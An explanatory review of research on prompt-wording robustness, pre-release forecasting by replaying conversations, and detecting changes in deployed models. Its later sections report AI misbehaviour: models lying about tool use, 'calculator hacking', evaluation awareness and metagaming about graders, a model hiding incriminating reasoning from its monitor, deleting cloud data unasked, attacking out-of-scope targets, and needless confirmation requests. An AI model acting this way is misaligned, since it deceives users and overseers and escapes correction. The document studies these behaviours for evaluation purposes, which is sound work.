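Other studies of varied templates are more encouraging. In *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025) trained models to label table columns. An existing system had labeled a column containing "on-schedule" as "Status Type" under one prompt and "Date" under another. After LoRA training on varied templates, scores stayed stable across templates. Training this way on a third of the data gave results comparable to training on all of it with a single template. This was one narrow task, which may be why LoRA worked better here than in the 52-task comparison.

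Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 data sets and tested them on 11 others with unseen tasks and templates. They scored replies by word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on many templates per data set instead of one raised the worst template's score from 0.210 to 0.363 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.308 to 0.449 for the smallest Qwen. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, several of the methods they tested made the worst template slightly worse. Every method left a large gap between the best and worst templates, at 40% to 57% of performance.

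A related master's thesis by Sadrieh, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, asks why varied templates don't help more. During training, a model computes a *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would make the correct answer more likely. Different wordings of the same example can push a parameter in opposite directions, and averaging their gradients then cancels part of the change. The thesis keeps the usual training objective, which is to make the correct answer more likely in every wording, and changes how the gradients are combined. Its main method, Prompt-TIES, works as follows:

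1. Write each example in the batch in all the available templates and compute a separate gradient $g_l$ for each template $l$.
2. In each gradient, set the smallest 20% of the values to zero.
3. For each parameter $p$, add up the remaining values. The sign of the total decides whether the parameter should go up or down.
4. Average only the values that agree with that sign, and ignore the others:

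$$g^{(p)} = \frac{1}{|A_p|}\sum_{l \in A_p} g_l^{(p)},$$

where $A_p$ is the set of templates that agree.

If three templates change a parameter by 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, ordinary averaging changes it by 0.13. Because the total is positive, Prompt-TIES averages only the positive values, 0.5 and 0.3, for a change of 0.4. A second version, Prompt-DARE, drops random values in step 2 instead of the smallest ones.

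In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the gradients from different templates were fairly similar overall, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Averaging them reduced their size by about a fifth. For 57% of the parameters, at least two templates gave gradients in opposite directions, compared with the 94% expected if five templates gave random directions.

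To measure robustness, the thesis calculates how much each example's score varies across templates, using only examples that the model gets right with at least one template. On the two small models, the new methods roughly halved this variance. Accuracy fell somewhat for the small Llama, while for the small Qwen it was the highest of any method. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models. The thesis attributes this to LoRA, which it used only for the larger models, but size and training method changed together, so we can't tell which was responsible.

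The gap between the best and worst templates also stayed wide, at 34% to 57% of average performance. The new methods mainly reduced cases where a template helps on one example and hurts on another. On average, such cases made up 54% of the variation between templates.

Making answers more consistent didn't always make them better. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer in every template for four of the six difficult examples that the thesis examines, but for one of those four, the answer was wrong. When the model no longer gets an example right in any template, that example stops adding to the measured variance, so the variance falls just as it would after a real improvement.

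Shuffling all the templates together raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points but did not reliably reduce the variance. It had the best average of any batch arrangement on three of the four models, so it is a sensible choice for a developer who wants better accuracy with little effort. Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend either shuffling or using one template per batch, and found that the latter most reliably improved the score on the worst template. In both studies, putting every wording of an example into the same batch worked less well, unless a method like Prompt-TIES resolved the conflicts.

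### Penalizing inconsistent answers

A training objective can also penalize a model directly for treating equivalent prompts differently. One method, PPCL, adds a term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_1, p_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's output probabilities under two wordings and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.1 under the other, the divergence is 0.37. For 0.9 and 0.8 it is only 0.01.

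Sadrieh and Štefánik found that PPCL usually did no better than training on varied templates. On the Llama models, it made outputs more alike for the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. CoIN trains a model to have similar internal states for equivalent prompts and dissimilar ones for different questions. It separated questions well when the text included the correct answer, as in training, but much less well when the model had only the prompt. Seleznyov and colleagues found that LoRA with a consistency penalty gave lower accuracy and a wider spread than LoRA without one.

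In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer consistently across wordings without using correct answers. If a model gives the same answer to more than half of the wordings of a question, their method trains it to give that answer to all of them. Otherwise, the method skips the question. An extra training term moves the model's predictions for wordings where it is uncertain toward its predictions for wordings where it is confident. Over 11 data sets, agreement between wordings rose by 11.62 points and the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 8.94. When they trained on one data set and tested on another, F1 improved in 74 of 80 cases. The method can turn a wrong majority answer into a consistent mistake, though the rise in F1 suggests that majorities were usually right.

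*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train directly for agreement across paraphrases. Other researchers use consistency training for safety. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to ignore irrelevant cues, such as the user's opinion about the answer or a jailbreak (text meant to get around its safety training), and to respond as it would without them. Matching the model's outputs defended against jailbreaks better than matching its internal states, but matching internal states had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the idea to other internal parts of the model and to more attacks, including long conversations with a hostile user.

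### When a model ignores differences that matter

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for making consistency a general training goal. They combine it with a measure of correctness, because a model could otherwise be perfectly consistent by always saying "yes". Their proposal also covers edits that should change the answer in a predictable way. A penalty that applies only to paraphrases could teach a model to ignore such edits.

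This has already happened with image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes images that change enough to belong to another class while the classifier's answer stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that training classifiers of handwritten digits to resist small changes made this problem worse. Its attack changed which digit an image showed and could reduce the accuracy of some of these classifiers to that of random guessing.

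Paired tests, like the scenarios that differ only in "couch" or "lamp", can detect the same problem in language models. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in which experts made small edits to questions, usually changing the correct answer. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, for example, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of events. A model passes only if it answers every version correctly. The experts wrote the edits without looking at a model's answers, so that the test wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. On ten data sets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions than on the originals.

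In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) swapped key words in 50 programming problems, such as "max" for "min", and gave the edited problems to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They then ran the resulting programs on the original problems' tests. A program that still passed had solved the original problem. They counted a failure as a reaction to the edit, and only 54% of the programs failed.

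Failing the old tests doesn't prove that a program solves the new problem, so 54% may overstate how often the models adapted correctly. Some prompts were also contradictory. If the text asks for a minimum but the function is still called "maxProfit", it isn't obvious which the model should follow. When Ismailov and Asanova gave the functions neutral names, the median share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. The original names had evidently helped the models recall a familiar solution.

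Tests of methods for reducing sensitivity to wording should include both paraphrases and edits that change the correct answer. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that match captions to images. It measures how much the match score moves when the caption is paraphrased, and how often the score falls when the caption names the wrong object, color or number. For a language model, the second measure should count only correct new answers, since a changed answer can still be wrong.

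Suppose that training raises a model's accuracy on paraphrases from 80% to 95% but lowers its accuracy from 85% to 60% on questions edited to change the correct answer. A test with only paraphrases would show a 15-point improvement and miss the decline. *When Punctuation Matters* and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* both measure accuracy as well as variation, which would expose a model that gave the same answer to every question. Neither includes pairs of questions in which a one-word difference changes the answer, so their results can't rule out a smaller loss of sensitivity to meaning.

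## Why release tests miss behaviour in use, and how replayed conversations forecast it

Rewording a test's questions shows how a model handles other versions of those questions, but not what it will do with requests the test doesn't cover. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps between release tests and use.

One reason release tests miss behaviour in use is that they cover only the situations their writers thought of, and people use a popular model for far more than that. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model receives the full range of real requests, however much it is tested beforehand.

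Safety testers also deliberately pick difficult or hostile prompts, so the failure rate in a test is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

The last is *evaluation awareness*, in which a model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently because of it. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, it would pass before release and misbehave afterwards.

### When people use a model that does well on its own

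Even a model that gives good answers may not help the people who consult it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomized trial of this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

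When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing the action and better at naming conditions.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so part of the drop happened before the model gave its suggestions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed. The rest happened afterwards, because many participants didn't include the right suggestion in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, while participants listed an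 average of 1.33 in their final answers. A shorter list has fewer chances to include a relevant condition, so this second drop isn't entirely due to poor judgment.

Wording also mattered. In the most extreme case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Medical exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which people using the models scored under 20%. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and it struggled with different scenarios than they did.

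The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models are now old. The participants also weren't actually ill or frightened. Newer models would probably do better on the exam questions, but only a new trial could show whether people using them would also do better.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, use real requests in place of invented ones. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

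1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep the conversation up to each message and remove everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix an LLM judge's instructions for each, and count how often each one occurs. This rate is the forecast.
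5. After release, use the same judge and instructions on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates with the forecast.

The sample contains users' own typos, missing details and long conversations in roughly the proportions found in real use, which a tester's paraphrases can't guarantee. But the replay stops after one reply, so it can't show whether the user understands or follows the advice, which was a large part of the problem in the Oxford trial. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

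Williams and colleagues mostly measure accuracy by the *multiplicative error*. If $f$ is the forecast rate and $a$ the actual one,

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{f}{a},\ \frac{a}{f}\right).$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures forecast error by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. In its example of a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. The ratio could be infinite if a sample contained no cases, so the researchers estimate each rate as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, where $K$ is the number of cases in $N$ replies. With no cases in 200,000 replies, the estimate is 0.25 per 100,000.

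### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software, so the results may not apply to those. The judge checked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about having used a tool.

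Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were real predictions, since the others were reconstructed for models already in use. Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered a new set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore couldn't have adjusted the new forecasts to fit the results, though they came too late to inform the release.

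The researchers compared the replay with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three launches, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%).

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. The difficult prompts produced no extremism failures in any of the models, so they couldn't indicate a direction, and the researchers counted these cases as misses. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Being unable to detect a change is a weakness in a test, but the 92% and 54% are based on few cases.

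Simply assuming that nothing would change was much harder to beat. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 rate | Error of the forecast | Error if we assume no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
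| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The forecast was better than the old rate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and the registered test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). That test scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of cases, which gives common behaviors more weight. A single behavior, fabricating facts, determined whether the forecast or the old rate scored better overall, so the result is weak evidence either way.

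For 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast had a smaller error than an assumption of no change. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and selecting those behaviors guarantees that the assumption of no change will be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast had the smaller error for only 3 of the other 9 behaviors.

Over all three launches, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others in every model. Last year's rates would probably correlate well with the actual rates too.

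### Why the replay setup caused the largest errors

*Calculator hacking* means that a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's time, $r_{\text{own}}$ the rate when it answers its own, and $a$ the actual rate. Then

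$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{a} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{own}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{own}}}{a}.$$

The first factor is the effect of using older conversations. The second factor is the effect of the replay setup, because the model and the conversations are the same as in real use. A perfect setup would make the second factor 1.

The two errors can also cancel. Suppose the actual rate is 100, replaying the model's own conversations gives 50, and replaying older ones gives 100. The forecast is exactly right only because replaying halved the rate and using older conversations doubled it.

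For the behaviors with the largest errors, most of the error came from the setup. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies worked differently from the software that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because a web search or a file may not return what it did in the original conversation.

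The choice of conversations mattered less, perhaps because people used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in similar ways. It could matter more after a bigger change in what a model can do. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. It may therefore be better to sample the most recent conversations, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

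### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by asking a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each complete transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it.

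| Source of the transcripts | Detector labeled it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

In each conventional test, the detector labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. When it misjudged real traffic, the users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

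The detector's answers show that a model could recognize a test when asked, but not that it did so while working or that this changed its behaviour. The other two measures come closer to showing this, but they miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, reports that during part of o3's training, explicit mentions of being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on such tests, although that training included no alignment tasks. In one scenario that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming, or reasoning about oversight, later fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

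### Replaying the work of agents

An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed by the time the task is replayed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore use another language model to simulate the tools. The simulator can see what happened in the original task, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool results and read from network services without changing anything.

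The test used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. The realism win rate, measured much as for the Petri transcripts, rose from 11.6% when the simulator had none of this extra help to 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the ideal 50%. More importantly, when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the rates of misbehavior were roughly the same as in real use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each worked on the same 54,218 internal tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be chance. But the monitor judged misbehavior from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore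 come from misbehavior that the monitor missed.

Evaluation awareness was also higher than in the ChatGPT study. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though the comparison isn't exact because that traffic came from several models. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

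### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5-series models. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

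These results are useful given the age of the data, but they hold mainly for ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five models and found errors about 37 times larger for behaviors tied to agent work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, so few resemble a long task. Auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the judge couldn't see that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

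Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising because Petri's scenarios are invented and test for serious misbehavior, while WildChat consists of everyday requests. Both rankings may reflect a general tendency to behave safely, or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on common, minor failures. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favored OpenAI's models.

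### Rare failures and new uses

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so difficult and adversarial tests are still needed for rarer failures. In one such test, described in the Astra system card, the UK AI Security Institute gave the model hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. Ordinary coding tasks would rarely create that situation.

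The audit for new misbehavior has a similarly short track record. Williams and colleagues report that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran it when they already knew about the behavior, which was also fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they found no new misbehavior in real traffic, so they could not test whether the audit would have missed any.

The forecast and the later measurement also use the same judge. If the judge misses half of all cases both times, the two rates will agree but both will be too low, and only a comparison with human labels would reveal the error.

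Past conversations also can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet. If a developer gives a chat model access to users' email, the old conversations contain no requests to send or delete messages, and replaying more of them won't add any.

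## Detecting change in a model that is already in service

A forecast made before release applies to one version of a model, running on particular servers with a particular system prompt. After release, the provider can change any of these without changing the name users see. To check whether the service's behavior has changed, a tester has to look for a change in answers that already vary from run to run.

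### What can change under the same name

The provider can replace the model's parameters with a further-trained version, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The provider can also rewrite the system prompt or change a default, such as how long the model reasons before answering. It can compress the model by storing each parameter with fewer digits, which saves memory but shifts the logits slightly. Even with the same model and settings, requests can go to a different type of server, or to a faulty one.

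Much of the change to a model in service is routine engineering. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the code that does the model's arithmetic on GPUs, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI also constantly adjusts how it spreads requests over its servers and tunes settings such as batch size for different kinds of work. It aims to produce equally good answers at a lower cost, and it has tools for checking the new code. But a new batch size alone can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

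An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's agent software passes the model at most 10,000 tokens of a tool's output unless the model requests a different limit. If a provider lowered such a limit, the model would receive less of a long file, and the agent's work might get worse even though the model hadn't changed. Developers can often request a dated version of a model, but the date usually fixes only the model's parameters.

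### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known evidence of such a change comes from Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, as Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues recount in *GardenBench* (2026).

Critics objected that the test confused a change in behavior with a loss of ability. Suppose a model can't determine whether a large number is prime, and it always answers "prime" in March and "composite" in June. On a list that contains only primes, its score falls from 100% to 0%, although its ability hasn't changed. On an even mix of primes and composites, it scores 50% both times. A score of 51% on yes-or-no questions may therefore mean that a model now gives the same answer every time, perhaps because it no longer works through the divisions first.

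The distinction made little immediate difference to a company whose product relied on the March version, because the same prompt now produced worse answers. But it does affect the remedy. A new prompt may get the model to work through the divisions again, but it can't restore an ability the model has lost. A tester who saves the full replies as well as the scores can check which of the two has happened.

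### Three server faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is a company's own account of a decline in quality. On August 5, Anthropic's software began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

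About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some people had a series of poor replies while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

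On August 25, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused a separate fault. The servers sometimes assigned a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer, so an English reply could contain a Thai word or a program could contain an obvious syntax error.

The remaining fault was in how the software found the most probable next tokens. It used a fast approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong candidates, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the underlying problem was fixed. After that, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

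Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and spot checks, and releases them to a small group of users first, but none of this revealed the faults. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a test task after a bad token. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the complaints seemed random because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms.

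Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, adding a check for unexpected characters, and deciding to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. The last change is important for catching routing faults, because a test on a separate server can't detect that users' requests are going to the wrong server.

### Changes to a product in 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again in spring 2026, but this time the servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three product changes.

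| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Faster replies, but users found the model less intelligent |
| After an idle hour, the software deleted earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once | March 26 to April 10 | The model became forgetful and repetitive |
| New system-prompt limits on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Worse coding |

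The new lines in the system prompt set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop on one evaluation out of several could be chance, although its appearance in two models makes that less likely.

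The fault that deleted reasoning was hard to find because an internal experiment and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tried the public version. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were often using different builds from customers.

Some of the evidence came from outside Anthropic. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The reported symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, though the company's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. Logs of ordinary work can also change because the tasks change, so repeating a fixed set of tasks gives clearer evidence of a change in the model.

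None of the three changes affected the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, so a tester who sent the same questions through it every day would have found nothing wrong.

### A daily test from outside

GardenBench is a test of this kind. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues wrote just over 100 short tasks in 11 groups, such as identifying a bird from a photo, decoding a word and solving a logic puzzle. Their software sends the tasks to models from seven companies at 2 a.m. and publishes the scores on a public dashboard. A full run costs less than $50. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite $40,000 for one run of a leaderboard that tests nine models on nine agent benchmarks, which is too much to spend every day.

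The test is easy to repeat because the prompts are identical each time and the tasks have fixed formats and exact answers. But with exact matching, a difference in behavior can look like a difference in ability, as in the GPT-4 study. Anthropic's models often added their reasoning when the prompt asked for only the answer, and the software marked those replies wrong even if the answer was right. If an update made a model stop adding its reasoning, its score would rise without any gain in ability. Replies that take over five minutes also count as failures, so a busy server can lower a model's score. This happened in 8% of cases for Kimi K2.6.

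From August 17 to 31, 2026, the rankings changed from day to day. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of GPT-5.5 on August 17 but behind it on August 23 and 26. (To save money, the testers didn't run the most expensive models daily.) Over the whole period, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. With a gap that small, we'd expect them to swap places often even if neither model changed. If the measured gap varies around a true value of 1 point with a standard deviation of 3 points, the weaker model will come out ahead on 37% of days.

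In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score peaked at almost 75% on July 26 and fell slightly the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model since releasing it. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the change may have caused the fall.

I think this is weak evidence. A score usually falls after a record high, because a record tends to include some luck. The announcement came two days after the dip, and the paper doesn't establish when the change took effect. Testing a dozen models on nine days also gives 96 comparisons between consecutive days, and about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. OpenAI's account of its work on GPT-5.6's servers also came out on July 29, but it doesn't date the individual changes.

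### How large a dip has to be

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report no error bars, but we can estimate how much a score from a test of this size should vary. For a model with 80% accuracy on 105 tasks, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{105}} = 0.039,$$

or 3.9 points. If the tasks on two days are unrelated, the difference between the scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 3.9 = 5.5$ points. The scores would have to differ by about 1.96 × 5.5 = 11 points to stand out from chance at the 5% level.

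GardenBench uses the same tasks every day, so a tester can do better by comparing each task's results on two days. Tasks that the model gets right on both days, or wrong on both, show no change and drop out of the comparison. McNemar's test is based on the idea that, if the model hasn't changed, the remaining tasks are as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Suppose ten of the 105 tasks have a different result on the second day, nine of them changing from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The score has fallen by eight tasks, or 7.6 points, which is too little to stand out in the unpaired comparison. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, is

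$$2 \times \frac{1 + 10}{2^{10}} = 0.021.$$

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so it would be reasonable evidence of a change. A seven-to-three split would not be, because a split at least that uneven happens by chance about a third of the time.

The test assumes that task results vary independently, but an overloaded server could lower many of them on the same day. A paired comparison of two days can't show whether that drop will last. The result also applies only to the tasks tested, so a model can get worse at other tasks while its bird identification stays the same.

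### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Scoring replies only as right or wrong leaves out most of the information in them. Their tone, length or wording can change while the model's accuracy stays the same, and such differences may be the earliest sign that the provider has changed something.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest monitoring a model in use with the same method they recommend for comparing two wordings, with answers collected before release as the baseline. It needs only the replies, so outsiders can use it through a commercial API. As well as the total variation distance, they calculate the entropy

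$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$. The quantity $2^H$ is the effective number of answers. It is 2 for an even split between two answers and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split. If the split moves from 90–10 to 60–40, the most common answer is the same as before, but the effective number rises to 1.96.

This works well for short answers, such as whether to approve a loan. For longer ones, Garcia-Lorite and Merino group replies with the same meaning before counting them. Without grouping, if no two replies match word for word, the total variation distance is 1 even when both sets come from an unchanged model.

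*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a *two-sample test* on the text itself, which asks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. One way to do this is to give each pair of replies a similarity score $k$ and compare the averages:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two replies from the reference model, and $y$ and $y'$ are two from the service. The result, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is close to 0 if replies from different sets are, on average, as similar as replies from the same set. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference set, 0.58 within the service set and 0.50 between the two sets, the result is 0.18.

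To test whether 0.18 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the replies to each prompt between the two sets and recalculate, perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the shuffled results reach 0.18, chance alone would produce a result that high about 1% of the time.

An outside tester can run an open model's published parameters and use the replies as the reference. With a closed model, the only reference is an earlier sample from the same service, so the comparison will miss any fault that was already present when the tester took that sample.

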